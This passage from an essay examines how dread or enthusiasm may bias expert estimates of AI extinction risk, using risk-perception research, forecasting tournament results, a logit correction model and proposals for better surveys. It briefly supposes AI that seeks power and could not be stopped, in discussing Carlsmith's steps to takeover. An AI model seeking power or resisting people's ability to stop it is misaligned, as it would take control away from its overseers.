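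In an experiment by Kahan, Slovic and others, about 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet close to 90% had an opinion on whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. Feelings had more influence on the opinions of people who already knew something about it, and of people who were given information during the study. If feeling only substituted for knowledge, it should have had less influence on these people. Kahan doesn't think this one experiment settles the matter, and better-informed people may have had better reasons for their feelings. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that experts' knowledge makes their feelings less influential.

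Kahan's theory strengthens the case for discounting when the question is about probability. If an egalitarian's fear of guns comes from egalitarian values, they would feel it whether guns killed many people or few. The fear may be a good reason to vote for gun control, but it isn't evidence about the number of deaths. Kahan accepts that experts know more than the public about the size of risks, but he thinks they have no special insight into which values the law should express.

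Sunstein doubts that the public's fears contain much wisdom even about values. Slovic suggests that laypeople have a "rival rationality", which considers things like dread and whether people choose to run a risk. Sunstein replies that people may just be wrong about how many deaths a hazard causes. In one of Slovic's lists of 90 hazards, people ranked smoking 9th and marijuana 85th. Smoking tobacco doesn't seem less voluntary than smoking marijuana, so people probably just thought tobacco killed far more people.

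He also worries that when people vividly picture a disaster, they overlook how unlikely it is. People will pay more for flight insurance that covers terrorism than for insurance that covers every cause, including terrorism. On questions of fact, he wants governments to follow the statistics.

Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argue that cultural outlooks pervade experts' risk assessments too, and that a democracy can't simply dismiss what the public thinks. But the second point doesn't show that the public's estimates are accurate, since a government can have a duty to listen to people even when their estimates are wrong.

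The two sides therefore disagree less about probability than about who should make policy. Sunstein accepts that some deaths deserve special attention, such as those of children or those involving great suffering, and Roeser accepts that facts should correct feelings that rest on factual mistakes. Neither position helps much with extinction, though, because there are no death statistics for AI takeover against which to check anyone's feelings.

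Whether to discount an AI researcher's estimate depends on what the feeling behind it is about. Horror at the thought of everyone dying is an appropriate response to how bad extinction would be, but it shouldn't raise the estimate, because extinction would be just as bad, and the researcher just as horrified by the thought, if its probability were one in a billion. Unease about how a particular model behaved in a test may be evidence if the researcher wouldn't have felt it about a safer model.

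Confusing how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be can also lead people to count its badness twice. A government should consider both when deciding how much to spend on prevention. If horror at the outcome has already raised the probability estimate, the badness affects the decision once through that estimate and again directly.

### A correction in both directions

If we knew how a judge felt about AI and how heavily they relied on that feeling, we could reverse its effect with the model from the first section:

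logit(evidence-based p) = logit(stated p) − b × a

A judge who dislikes AI (a = +1.5) might estimate 25%, and one who likes it (a = −1.5) might estimate 1%. If b is 0.5, feeling multiplies the first judge's odds by about 2.1 (e^0.75) and divides the second's by the same factor. Removing this effect lowers 25% to about 14% and raises 1% to about 2%. The table shows how much the adjusted estimates depend on b.

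| Reliance on feeling (b) | Judge who said 25% | Judge who said 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 9% | 3% |
| 1.17 | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Feeling explains none of the disagreement in the top row of the table and all of it in the bottom row. Nobody has measured a or b for AI experts, so we don't know which row is closest to the truth, or even whether people who give high figures dislike AI. The example shows only that a correction must apply to low estimates as well as high ones. A critic who marks down every high estimate as alarmist and leaves the low ones alone will make the average too low if enthusiasm has influenced any of the low ones.

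Roeser gives reasons to suspect that feelings sometimes influence experts' estimates. Experts can be enthusiastic about technologies they develop, and they may have funding and prestige at stake. She suggests that they try to empathise with the people their technology might harm. That should help them judge whether a risk is acceptable, but it could make their probability estimates less accurate, because it adds a second feeling to offset the first.

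Complacency can also do harm. When the US Environmental Protection Agency compared its experts' views with the public's in the late 1980s, the public was very worried about nuclear accidents and radioactive waste, which the experts didn't rank. But as Sunstein notes, the public put indoor radon and indoor air pollution at the bottom of its list of health risks, and the experts rated both as high. Anyone who had corrected only for public alarm would have missed these two risks.

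When a and b are unknown, it is usually better to widen the range around an estimate than to move the estimate itself. Suppose a researcher says 10%, and we know only that a is between −2 and +2 and b is no more than 0.8. The evidence-based figure could then be anywhere from about 2% to 35%.

### What happened to the forecasts

If we can't measure the feeling behind an estimate, we might look instead at whether the forecaster's other predictions came true. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to what happened in AI.

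| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

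Both groups underestimated AI's abilities, the superforecasters more than the experts. These results make it hard to argue that the experts were too excitable about AI and the superforecasters sensibly calm.

The four results aren't independent, because a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could explain most of them. If they were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios between the columns. Each question alone favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1, and the four together probably favour them only somewhat more strongly.

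The experts also expected too much of climate technology. Their median forecast was that carbon-capture plants would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters about the cost of green hydrogen. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their higher expectations could reflect enthusiasm for their own subjects, although the two fields had different experts. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

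The 2025 AI forecasting survey is useful because many of its participants were worried about AI. Three-quarters of the 421 forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outdo people at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Most had come to the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Early in 2025, the participants predicted where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results with the survey's organisers.

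| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, where 1 matches a human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity challenges) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
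| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

If general alarm had inflated everything these people believed about AI, they should have overestimated its progress. They overestimated only one of five test scores, and AI companies earned almost twice what respondents expected. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise from "medium" to "high" its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it. Respondents did greatly overestimate how worried the public would become. But the survey didn't measure feelings, and it had no comparison group of people who were relaxed about AI.

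### Why near-term accuracy says little about extinction

The most direct evidence comes from the tournament. Participants who did better on the 38 questions gave about the same estimates of long-term risks as those who did worse, with all the correlations close to zero. So this kind of skill can't yet help us choose between the high and low estimates, though one may still be better than the other.

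Knowing how capable AI will be also answers only part of the question. Test scores are evidence mainly about the first of Carlsmith's six steps, whether people can build very capable AI. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would seek power or whether people could stop it. The sceptics in the institute's later project already expected very capable AI by 2100, so faster progress needn't change their minds about extinction.

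Test scores are only loosely related to everyday usefulness. Epoch AI points out that the tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real AI research, so a model can do well on them without being able to automate a research team. The forecasters who predicted RE-Bench scores almost exactly were badly wrong about revenue only a year ahead.

Feeling may also influence short-term forecasts less than long-term ones. Someone predicting next year's AI test scores can extend a trend, and will soon look foolish if they are wrong. Extinction forecasts have neither safeguard. A person could therefore have an excellent record of predicting AI progress and still give an extinction estimate that comes largely from dread or confidence that things will work out.

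### Checking an estimate

Surveys could do more to reveal the influence of feeling. The easiest improvement is to ask half the experts for a percentage and half for an answer in the form "1 in X", and to give everyone the same examples of rare events. This would isolate the effect of the format, which the test on college graduates couldn't do. The examples may also be useful in themselves. Slovic's participants learned how many people die in car accidents before they estimated deaths from various causes, and Sunstein thinks people need an anchor like this to get anywhere near the right number.

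Surveys can also ask people for the steps and reasons behind their estimates. In the 2025 survey, some people predicted RE-Bench scores above about 1.8, which seems to be the highest possible average. Their written reasons suggested that they hadn't thought about the limit. On Cybench, some had assumed that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores. Without the written reasons, an outsider might have put these ordinary mistakes down to excitement or complacency.

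The reasons people give for an answer aren't always what led them to it. Sunstein describes an experiment in which people chose between two identical items of clothing. Most picked the one on the left, then said it had a better texture or colour. An AI researcher could just as sincerely give good reasons for an estimate that began as a feeling. Asking what would change the estimate, as the Forecasting Research Institute did, at least gives other people something to check.

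Asking experts for the same estimate again after a delay would show how much it depends on their mood that day. Carlsmith's remark about his own mood suggests that the effect could be large, but no published study seems to have retested AI researchers' extinction estimates in this way. If passing moods are the problem, averaging several answers that the same person gives on different days should reduce their effect.

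Averaging across people has a similar benefit. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But neither kind of averaging removes a feeling that lasts for years or that most of the group shares.

Finally, surveys could **record feeling separately from probability** by asking how likely extinction is, then how bad it would be, then how the person feels about AI. People who want to express horror could then do so in an answer other than the probability. There is some evidence that this works, since the laypeople in *Rating the Risks* gave fairly sensible estimates of annual deaths from hazards whose "risk" they rated very differently from experts. But Sunstein notes that people asked only about deaths still overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate less dramatic ones, such as asthma and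 diabetes.

Judging by the German students who predicted share prices, asking about feelings probably wouldn't distort the answers much.

A survey like this would supply the missing a in the model, but not b, because a correlation between feeling and probability wouldn't show which caused the other. Finding no correlation would be more informative because, if the experts' feelings about AI varied a good deal, it would suggest that b is small and that their figures need little correction in either direction.
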